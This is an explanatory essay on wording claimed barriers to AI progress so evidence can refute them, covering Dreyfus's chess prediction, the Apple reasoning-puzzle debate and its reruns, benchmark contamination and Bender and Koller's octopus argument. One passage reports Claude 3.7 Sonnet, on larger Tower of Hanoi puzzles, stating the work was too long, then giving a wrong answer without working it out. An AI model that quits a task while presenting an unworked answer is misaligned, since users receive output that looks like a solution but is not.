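# How to state claimed barriers to AI progress so they can be falsified

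## What a barrier claim says and what would refute it

A barrier claim states that a named kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system will never reach a named ability, or will not reach it by a given method, within given resources or by a given date. People have made such claims for about as long as there have been computers, at various times naming common sense, understanding, learning from few examples and coping with the unfamiliar as the missing ability. Forecasters care about these claims because a true one rules out a large set of futures, but many are worded so loosely that no event could refute them.

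Most barrier claims made today concern neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers loosely resemble the connections between brain cells. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, adjusting them example by example to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Pretraining is the first stage of training, on a huge and general collection of data, usually with the task of predicting the next fragment of a text. A large language model is a neural network, typically with billions of adjustable numbers, that has been pretrained on text and then, usually, trained further to follow instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems.

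### The parts of a claim

The claim "computers will never really translate" is too vague to argue about usefully. It needs to specify a class of systems (every digital computer, or only programs with hand-written grammars), an ability (conveying the gist, or producing a text fit to print), a limit on resources, and a date. It also needs to specify what a forecaster should expect to see, or not see, if it is true.

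The consequence is easy to forget, and some impressive claims have almost none. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, discuss an argument by Bruce Edmonds that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The argument allows for a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it is almost no use to a forecaster, even though it looks at first like a proof against AI.

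Claims also differ in strength. Here are four versions of one claim, as a sceptic might have put them in 1965.

| Strength | Example | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | No machine will ever beat the world chess champion. | A win by any machine |
| Impossible for this method | No program that works by searching through moves will ever do it. | A win by a program of that kind |
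| Too costly | No program will do it on a computer that costs under $10 million. | A win within the budget |
| Not by this date | No program will do it before 1976. | A win before 1976 |

Success by a quite different method would refute the claim in the first row but not the one in the second. People who argue about barriers constantly switch between these claims, often without noticing. They defend the second when challenged and return to the first afterward. Unless the cost version includes a date, falling prices may refute it without anyone having had a new idea.

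All four differ from a present limitation. "No chess program plays well" describes existing programs, and it becomes a barrier claim only when someone adds a reason why more work of the same kind won't help. A bottleneck is also different, because it slows progress but can be overcome with time and money. Armstrong and colleagues draw a related distinction between grind and insight. Grind is hard work applied to a problem with confidence that it will be enough, and people can estimate fairly well how long it takes. Insight requires an unexpected idea, and nobody knows how to predict when it will come. Their example was the difficulty of predicting when someone would prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was unsolved when they wrote. Someone who thinks that AI lacks one insight therefore has grounds for wide uncertainty about dates, but not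 for saying "never."

### Refutation and its loopholes

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific statement must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Armstrong and colleagues count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including statements that something is impossible. For example, the law of conservation of energy is a prediction that every attempt to build a perpetual motion machine will fail. A statement counts as a prediction if people who believe it expect to see different things from people who don't.

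One success refutes a claim that machines will "never" do something, but no number of failures confirms it, because the success might come next year. Failures still count as evidence, and likelihood ratios measure how much by comparing how probable the failures were with and without a real barrier. If the claim is instead "not by the end of 2027", it will have proved true or false by 1 January 2028. Optimistic claims also need a deadline, since "Machines will one day do everything people do" can come true but can never fail. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made predictions with and without a specific deadline in a single talk in 1957, as Muehlhauser (2016) recounts in a study of old AI forecasts. Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind, and also that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.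 The first prediction can't be scored, and Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant by it. The chess prediction was clearly wrong, by three decades.

Sometimes a claim has no explicit falsifiable part, and the reader has to infer one. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that a formal system can express but cannot prove. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, this puts no limit on what a machine can do. The intuition behind it does yield a weaker, testable prediction that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. They also warn that a reader who infers such predictions can cheat by overstating an opponent's claim or understating a favoured one.

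There is a deeper difficulty, usually named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. No hypothesis makes a prediction on its own. It does so only together with auxiliary assumptions, the things that a test takes for granted. Gillies, a philosopher of science, sets the logic out as a schema, which in simplified form runs:

- If hypothesis H and auxiliaries A are all true, then we observe O.
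- We do not observe O.
- So H is false, or something in A is false, and the result does not tell us which.

For a barrier claim, H might be "no large language model has common sense." A would include "nobody can pass this test without common sense" and "the system never saw the questions in training." O is "the system fails." If the system passes, the sceptic can give up H, or can reply that the test was too easy or that the questions had leaked. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles meant to require common sense, ended in this sort of argument. Optimists can make similar excuses when a system fails, saying that the instructions were poor or that the system had too little computing time. Any of these excuses may be true, so they are hard to dismiss. Quine thought that a person could hold on to any belief "come what may" by changing enough other beliefs, if need be by deciding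 that the contrary evidence was a hallucination.

Scientists do rescue theories this way, and sometimes they are right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers postulated another planet, Vulcan. But Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

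The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such rescues. A revision is progressive if it predicts something new and some of its predictions are confirmed, and degenerating if it only accommodates the bad result. Neptune is a model of a successful revision. Vulcan was never found, but observers could test the proposal because it specified where to look. It would have been degenerating to insist that Vulcan was there but that no telescope could ever see it.

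When an AI system passes a test that a sceptic said it would fail, the sceptic might reply that the questions had leaked, and predict that no system of this kind will get more than half of a new, unpublished set right before 2028. This new prediction could also turn out to be false. Another sceptic might reply that the system can't have been using common sense, since machines have none. That reply keeps the original claim but empties it of content, because no test result could now refute it.

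### Turing's list

The mathematician Alan Turing was already collecting barrier claims in 1950. People who make them, Turing (1950) wrote, grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far but say that no one will ever make one do X. His examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

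Turing noticed that people seldom gave any support for these statements, and suspected that they came from unconscious generalisation. A person has seen thousands of machines, all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and able to do very few different things, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He thought many of the limitations came from the tiny storage capacity of the machines people knew, rather than from anything common to all machines. The complaint that a machine cannot show much variety of behaviour was "just a way of saying" that it cannot store much, and until shortly before he wrote, room for even a thousand digits had been very rare.

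This diagnosis explains why someone might believe a barrier claim on bad grounds, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. A feature shared by every machine so far might be shared by every possible machine, and Turing conceded that he had no very convincing positive arguments for the opposite view. The diagnosis does give us a reason to ask, of any such claim, whether the argument for it applies to machines of this class in general or only to the ones the speaker has seen.

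Turing also tried to turn some of the items into tests, with mixed results. Ada Lovelace had written that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that this was a fair reading of the evidence Lovelace had, and that it left open what later machines might do. The stronger claim, that a machine can never do anything really new, was harder to test, so Turing replaced it with the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, which he could answer directly. He reported that machines surprised him frequently. He expected critics to reply that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. This reply protects the original claim by rejecting an auxiliary assumption, that surprising us is evidence of originality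 in the machine. Turing recognized that it led back to arguments about consciousness, where no performance by a machine would count as evidence.

### Dreyfus and the chess program

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, the MIT philosopher Hubert Dreyfus listed things machines couldn't do and gave a reason why progress would stop. Field after field showed the same pattern: early dramatic success, then large promises, then unexpected difficulty. Dreyfus attributed this to human ways of handling information that digital computers lacked. One was "fringe consciousness," the background awareness through which a chess player notices that a rook is undefended before starting to count out moves. Another was the ability to tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental, and a third was tolerance of ambiguity.

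Dreyfus used this to predict where machines should succeed as well as where they should fail, which makes the report unusual. He thought that simple association, such as word-by-word translation, could be programmed, and so could simple formal tasks, such as checkers and reading a typed page. Complex formal tasks, such as chess and go, could be programmed only to a small extent. Tasks that depend on unstated context, such as translating natural language properly, could not be programmed at all. Dreyfus wrote that "the boundary is near" and that significant progress on the last two groups would require computers of an entirely different sort.

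The most quotable evidence came from chess. Simon's ten years were nearly up, and the program he built with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Dreyfus wrote that still "no chess program can play even amateur chess." Within about two years, Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, had written one that could. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher there, arranged for Dreyfus to play it, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with his line about amateur chess underneath. Dreyfus protested that the line was a statement of fact, not a prediction.

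Dreyfus was right on the narrow point. He reported a limitation that existed at the time, correctly as far as anyone has shown, but later retellings have inflated his claim. According to one on CASTAC's anthropology blog, Dreyfus believed that a computer could not beat even a child, but in the 1965 report the child appears in an account of a game already played. The same blog repeats Greenblatt's remark that Dreyfus wasn't a particularly good player, which casts doubt on the auxiliary assumption that Dreyfus was a fair stand-in for "amateur".

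But this defence created a dilemma, which Papert (1968) set out in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long and angry reply. If Greenblatt's program was not a "significant development" because it fell short of the world title, then the boundary lay somewhere above ordinary human play, and researchers who hoped to match ordinary people were not deluded. If it was a significant development, then the kind of evidence Dreyfus relied on had just led to a wrong answer, and nobody could say where to trust it next. Papert also separated three claims that the report had treated as one: that there is a limit somewhere, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit was close. The claim that a limit exists is useless to a forecaster without the claim that it is close.

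Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored quantities, above all the size of computers. Chess offers about 30 legal moves in a position and checkers about 7, so a program that looks six moves ahead faces 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play in chess and 7⁶, or about 118,000, in checkers. That is a big difference, but one of degree, and computers were getting faster. Speed alone would not have been enough, though. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, which ran one of the first chess programs. Since 2.9 million is between 30⁴ and 30⁵, the extra speed lets a brute-force program look only about four moves further ahead. Programmers also needed better ways to skip hopeless lines. They found them, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

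Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's 1965 report astoundingly prescient. Dreyfus had no background in computing, yet he correctly predicted that the optimism of the day would fade and saw why ambiguity in language would defeat the programs of the time. Muehlhauser, who expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, read the original and found it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. Both fault Dreyfus for overreach or loose wording. Armstrong and colleagues think he pushed good observations to extremes and failed to foresee that researchers would find new methods. (They quote him as writing that the boundary "may be near," which is milder than what he wrote.) They also don't let his later explanations soften the original text, which seems the right rule for judging anyone's predictions.

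They also credit him with seeing that decent chess computers were a long way off. Papert thought a creditable one had arrived by 1967. Both judgments can be right because nobody had defined "decent". Specifying a tournament rating in 1965 would have settled the question.

The larger dispute is about the class of systems. Muehlhauser observes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" where the context shows that he meant a digital computer running the hand-written rules of 1960s AI. On that reading, he was right about translation, which became good only when programs learned from examples, but wrong about chess, because Deep Blue won by fast search guided by human-made rules, much the approach he had dismissed. If he meant any digital computer, he was wrong about translation too, since neural networks now translate and they run on digital chips. Some passages do require this broader reading,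 such as the one where he holds that a digital computer lacks tolerance of ambiguity by definition. Dreyfus had even quoted a description that fits neural networks, from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who imagined a machine in which no single component has a simple, describable function. Dreyfus thought this would require new hardware, but a new kind of program was enough.

### What becomes of a claim

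When people take a barrier claim seriously, someone eventually operationalizes it by replacing a general word such as "understanding" with a test whose outcome both sides would interpret the same way. The test is often a surrogate task, a narrow one that stands in for a broad ability nobody can measure directly, as chess once did for intelligence. If systems keep failing the test, the claim stands. If they pass, its holders may drop it, making it a retired claim, such as "No computer will beat the world chess champion." Or they may restate it with a harder test, a later date or a narrower class of systems, making it a moved claim. Moving a claim is fine if the new version could be proven wrong in a new way. The narrow reading of Dreyfus would have been a better claim than the wide one if he had committed himself to it in 1965. Other claims, such as the one Turing discussed that no machine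 could enjoy strawberries and cream, still stand because nobody has found a test that both sides would accept.

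## From an observed failure to a claimed limit

Most barrier claims begin with an observed failure rather than an argument about what machines are. Someone sees a system get something wrong and infers that systems like it always will. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, published in June 2025, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, discussed a report that several language models could not solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks. He inferred from this that nobody would "solve physics" with such systems.

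Spelled out, the inference needs five premises:

1. This system failed at the task.
2. It had a fair chance to succeed.
3. The failure is typical of how it does on tasks that need the ability.
4. Other systems of its class fail for the same reason.
5. More scale or training will not remove that reason.

Critics usually have direct evidence only for the first claim. Someone who gives each of the other four an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only a 41% chance.

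Even the first premise, that the model failed, can be false. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on how language models apply rules with chains of exceptions, originally reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 7 of 11 such questions right at low reasoning effort. A later version withdraws the result. None of the scripts kept with the paper reproduces it, and a rerun on the same questions produced 11 correct answers. The most likely cause of the original score was the software that ran the test.

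### Old models and trick questions

In 2017 the computer scientists Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested the best reading-comprehension systems of the time on altered passages from SQuAD, a benchmark in which a system answers questions about a short text. They used an algorithm to add distracting text to the passages. The systems did badly on the altered passages, though people coped with them. The experiment was sound, and it showed that some claims about these systems were exaggerated.

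Samuel Bowman, a language-processing researcher at New York University, compares the scores of the best system that Jia and Liang studied with those of two later systems in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much a system's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| System | Year | Original SQuAD | First altered set | Second altered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
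| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In two years the shortfall from a perfect score fell by about half, from 61 points to 31 on the first altered set and from 50 to 23 on the second. XLNet still lost 20 points to the alterations, so the weakness remained. But ReasoNet had learned from SQuAD alone, while BERT and XLNet were pretrained on general text, so much of the 2017 failure was specific to an older way of building systems. People still cited the 2017 result as a fact about the whole class of systems. Bowman quotes an award-winning 2020 paper that used it to support a statement about "current deep learning systems."

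Papers that analyse models tend to lag behind the newest ones. Bowman drew a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained models, all from one 2021 conference. None of them looked at a model released after the summer of 2019, and five looked only at BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. At a second conference later that year, it was two years. Careful analysis takes time, and researchers like to work on models where they can reproduce earlier effects. But anyone who surveys such a literature will compare the successes of this year's systems with the weaknesses of systems three years older. This tends to understate what current systems can do. Bowman notes that developers deliberately repeat old successes on each new model, but nobody sets out to repeat the failures, so a published failure can go out of date without anyone noticing.

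Bowman's other complaint is about test sets built from a model's mistakes. Typically, a writer types questions to a model, sees its answers at once, and earns a reward for finding questions that it gets wrong. Those questions become the test. The model they were written against then scores zero by construction, and similar models also do badly. Any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a test built from them, so the score doesn't measure how often the model is right. Even a competent person would score 0% on a test made up of cases where they disagreed with the majority about what a sentence implies, as careful human annotators sometimes do. Such sets help researchers find weak spots, but they can't support the third premise, that the failure is typical, because their makers deliberately chose untypical questions.

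### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

A reader who knows to look can spot old models and trick questions fairly easily, but it is harder to tell whether a test was fair. For example, people have argued over the report behind Marcus's remark about physics, and rerun its tests, for more than a year.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested large reasoning models, which are language models whose training teaches them to write out a long stretch of working before they answer. The researchers, who were at Apple, distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because the models might have seen the questions. They used four puzzles that they could make larger at will:

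- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checkers Jumping, two rows of n coloured checkers change places along a line, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
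- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The team ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the attempt a failure. Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks (31 moves), but its accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 (127 or 255 moves). Most of the models failed River Crossing at 3 pairs (11 moves) and Checkers Jumping at 4 checkers a side (24 moves). Two other findings looked worse: near the point of collapse the models wrote less working, though they had plenty of room for more, and giving them an algorithm for the puzzle didn't help. The paper suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning."

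One early objection was that the answers were too long to write down. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes. The main models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A 13-disk answer would need about 82,000, which is over the limit, but an 8-disk answer would need only about 2,600. So the token limit can't explain a collapse at 8 disks. Lawsen concedes this, and Marcus made the same point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the sizes above 12 disks.

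Lawsen's fallback explanation was that the models chose to stop early, and some evidence supports this. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, reran part of the experiment and read the output. He reports in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) that from 9 disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the job needed too many tokens to do by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then give a wrong answer without working. This explains the shrinking amount of working without appealing to a "fundamental" limit, but it doesn't explain the trouble at 7 and 8 disks. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move in an 8-disk attempt usually came around move 40 or 50, long before length could matter, though a model that was no longer working through the puzzle might also make an early mistake.

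A Claude model wrote most of Lawsen's paper, which Marcus describes in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* as a joke that went viral and contained mathematical errors. The paper's best objection is still correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat has three seats, but the Apple team set such puzzles and marked the models wrong for failing them. In their reply, they restrict the analysis to smaller sizes and explain that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, which understates the problem. They also argue that the error hardly matters because the models were already failing at three pairs.

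### What the reruns found

That last defence did not hold for a different model. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable puzzles. The model had little trouble with the two-seat boat, which the other models had failed with at three pairs, and with four seats it reliably got 100 pairs across. The hard cases were four or five pairs with three seats, where very few sequences of moves work.

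The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. The same team asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, and success still dropped off at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model working on the puzzle in conversation did worse. They had difficulty with as few as 4 disks and often moved the same disks back and forth.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on each move must have fallen as the puzzles grew. A small, constant error rate would also make a model fail once a puzzle was long enough, but it would not explain so steep a drop. A model that finishes 31 moves in 95% of attempts should, at the same error rate per move, finish 255 moves in about 66% of them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was close to zero. One possible cause is the model's own earlier output, which accumulates in its context and may distract it.

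Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, removed that suspect. Their system, MAKER, starts a fresh call to a language model for every single move and shows it only what it needs for that move. It then asks again until one answer is k votes ahead of any other. If a model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins the vote with probability

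1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 99%, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves when k = 3 and about once in a hundred million when k = 4. A puzzle with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so the chance of a perfect run is about a third with k = 3 and about 99% with k = 4. MAKER completed a task of over a million steps without an error, using fairly small models that don't write out long chains of reasoning.

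The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, and sometimes they aren't. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that in Checkers Jumping a model may handle nearly every position easily but get a few particular ones wrong more than half the time. Voting makes this worse, since the wrong answer wins. Their remedy was to have the model write out eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, because a bad move often leads to a visible contradiction a little later. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 checkers a side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. This result isn't directly comparable with the 2025 models' failure on the 24-move version, because Pushkin and Abbé put the winning strategy in the prompt and used an outside program to keep track of the board. The Apple team had also supplied an algorithm for this puzzle, but it was a trial-and-error search with backtracking,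 so the models still had to do the searching. Different models failed on largely different positions. This finding bears most on the fourth premise, because it is hard to reconcile with a cause that the whole class shares.

Evidence also counts against the fifth premise. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task a model can carry out when no planning is required. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it did not write out its working. The reasoning version of the same model, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 over 2,100. Larger models and longer working both helped a great deal.

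Models working alone still had some limit in 2026. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) used a different task, whose depth the experimenters could set. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 10 of 10 questions at depth 15 and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 6, but both collapsed at much greater depths. Most of the problem went away when the models could write and run code.

The two sides still disagree mainly about whether code should count. Shojaee and colleagues compare their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. Software would give the answer, but the teacher wants to know whether the student understands. Marcus agrees, and adds that success with code is a victory for his view that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic programs. Chan asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots come with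 a code interpreter. Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different barrier claims. A claim about what a network can work out unaided needs a test without tools, but such a test is unfair if the claim is about what AI systems will be able to do in the world, as Marcus's line about physics is.

### Performance and competence

Following Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the internal knowledge behind a capacity, from performance, the behaviour that displays it (*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, 2024). Someone who knows how to do long division may still make a mistake when tired. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines. When a machine errs in a way that no person would, it may lack the underlying capacity, or something superficial may have kept it from showing that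 capacity. Firestone advises making comparisons "species-fair" by putting people and machines under the same constraints before drawing conclusions from a difference between them.

Comparisons of this kind often include no measurements of real people. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that critics are very suspicious of the machine's score but hardly examine the human one, so they judge the machine against an inflated idea of what people can do. The Apple paper gives no human scores for its puzzles. Chan admits that he almost certainly couldn't write out the 1,023 moves for 10 disks without a mistake, and would write a script instead. Marcus answers that human weakness is no excuse, since people build computers precisely to avoid such errors. That is a fair complaint about a product, but with it he gives up the original argument. If people who can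 reason also fail the test, failing it is poor evidence that a model can't reason.

An optimist can abuse the distinction by answering every failure with "it has the competence, it just didn't perform." To pass Lakatos's test, the optimist has to name an obstacle and predict that the system will succeed once someone removes it. This makes elicitation important. The term covers the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training that testers use to get a system to show what it can do. MAKER's builders, for example, named an obstacle (the clutter of earlier moves) and a remedy, and the failure disappeared. Lawsen also tried to show competence, by asking several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They did very well, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. But programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common online, and Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models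 had probably seen them in training.

### Passing without the ability

If the test problems, or close copies of them, had been in the training data, the models could have produced a correct program from memory. This is called contamination, and it is the most common reason people credit a model with an ability it lacks. That error is the opposite of the one Bowman worries about, and people who are impressed by AI are as prone to it as sceptics are to the other.

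Shojaee and colleagues found a possible case of contamination before they turned to puzzles. The AIME is an American mathematics contest for school students, with new questions every year. Human contestants did better on the 2025 paper than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 questions were, if anything, easier, but the models did worse on them. One explanation is that the 2024 questions and their solutions had been online long enough to get into the training data. Two exams provide little evidence, and the researchers offer contamination only as a possibility, but the method is good because it compares old questions with new ones and uses human scores to check that the difficulty hasn't changed. Other researchers write private questions or change the names and numbers in well-known ones.

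Generating new puzzles only partly prevents models from relying on what they saw in training. A model may never have seen the moves for 9 disks in Tower of Hanoi written out but still have read many explanations of the general method. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models did so badly on River Crossing because large examples of it are rare on the web. If so, some of the difference in performance between the puzzles comes from familiarity, and neither the 31 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi nor the early failure in River Crossing measures reasoning alone.

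A system can also pass a test of questions it has never seen by using a shortcut, a feature of the questions that happens to correlate with the right answer. The first row of Bowman's table can be read this way. In 2017 a system scored 81 on SQuAD, which looked like reading comprehension. Adding text that people could ignore lowered the same system's score to 39, which showed that much of the 81 had come from something simpler than comprehension. The experiment refuted an optimistic claim about the systems of 2017, but years later people mistakenly used it as evidence about systems that nobody had tested.

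Inferring an ability from a success therefore requires premises much like the five above: that the system really passed, that the questions were new to it, that the result is typical, and that no shortcut would have been enough to pass. A sceptic who demands all this before inferring an ability, but infers a limit from an old model's failure on one prompt, is applying a double standard.

### What a failure report should state

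Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether that model is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it. This addresses both outdated evidence and tests built from model errors. Bowman applies the rule only to failures, reasoning that the next generation of models is likely to repeat a success but may well not repeat a failure.

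To show that the test was fair, a report also needs the exact prompt, the tools and token budget, the number of attempts, proof that every question has an answer, and some human scores under the same conditions. Someone should read the raw output too, because a program that only marks moves right or wrong would mark a refusal the same way as a bad move. Chan noticed the refusals by reading the output.

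The last two premises need different evidence. A critic who blames a particular cause should try removing it to see whether the failure goes away, as Meyerson and colleagues did with the accumulated history. For a claim that a limit will last, Chan wants either a mathematical result that applies to real systems or a strong trend across many of them. He also wants an explanation of why the limit hasn't stopped the same models from doing useful things such as writing software, and a reason to think that researchers who try to overcome it will fail.

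The Apple paper did reasonably well on the first of these lists and poorly on the last. It named its models, used some of the best available at the time, gave them a generous budget and ran 25 attempts at each size. After the criticism, the researchers also switched off the randomness in how DeepSeek-R1 picks its next token, to check whether that caused the collapse, and the collapse came slightly earlier. These results support a claim about a handful of models from early 2025, each writing a complete solution in one go without tools. To establish a fundamental barrier, the researchers would have needed to show that the collapse stayed at about the same size across generations of models, and they had tested only one.

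## Lack of understanding

The claim that an AI system doesn't understand language can be philosophical or predictive. The philosophical claim is that the system lacks understanding whatever it does, so that even a system that translated flawlessly would only be shuffling symbols. The predictive claim is that the system will fail at certain tasks because it lacks understanding. Only the predictive claim can inform a forecast of what systems will be able to do, but people often use the same words for both and take an argument for one as an argument for the other.

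### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle gave the philosophical claim its best-known defence. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the shapes against the rulebook, copies out other shapes as instructed, and passes them back. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts, the man would pass the Turing test in Chinese, because a questioner could not tell his written replies from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing the man lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

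Critics replied that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant. Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years, but a forecaster can ignore the dispute because both sides assume that the room gives fluent answers in Chinese. Searle (1980) claimed in *Minds, Brains and Programs* that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, the property that thoughts have of being about something. He set no limit on what the program might do, so a machine that spoke perfect Chinese would not refute his claim.

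### The octopus

A more recent argument begins in the same way but then makes predictions. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the initials stand for natural language understanding), argued that language models cannot learn meaning from text alone. Simplified, the core of it runs:

1. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. In symbols, M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use e to convey. To understand e is to recover i.
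3. A language model is a system trained only to predict strings. Its training data contains the e of each pair but never the i.
4. So the model has too little to learn M from, however much text it sees.

Anyone who accepts the definitions should probably accept the conclusion, but the conclusion alone implies nothing about behaviour. Bender and Koller then predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" because it can't connect its words to the world. They don't specify how sensitive the test has to be, so if a model passes one, a defender can always say the test wasn't sensitive enough.

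They illustrate the prediction with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat over an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, and asks for suggestions, the octopus falls back on "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in similar conversations. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice, and the octopus has no idea what to say.

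Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would fail because people constantly come up with new things to say, so without meaning it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system either grasps meaning, in their sense, or memorises. But predicting text well might lead a system to build a structured internal model of what the text describes, and such a model might be enough to answer new questions. The argument from definitions doesn't rule this out. The octopus also has much less to learn from than a real language model, since it has only overheard two people chatting, while the text used to train a model on the web includes a lot of advice about bears.

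### The prompts in the appendix

Bender and Koller tried two prompts on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and printed the first five completions of each. The first prompt asked what to do about a bear when only some sticks were available, and the completions included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. The second was "Three plus five equals". Four completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and one gave no number. Bender and Koller wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM."

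The remark about the sum is the paper's most useful sentence for a forecaster because it names a class of systems and a task whose answer everyone agrees on. It was also wrong by the time the paper was presented in July 2020. OpenAI had described GPT-3 that May, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 was a pure language model in the paper's sense, trained only to predict text. It got 77% of two-digit additions right with no worked examples in the prompt and 100% with them. These sums are harder than three plus five, though they were written in digits instead of words. With examples, it also got 80% of three-digit additions right. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of these three-digit problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 can't have memorized the answers to most of them.

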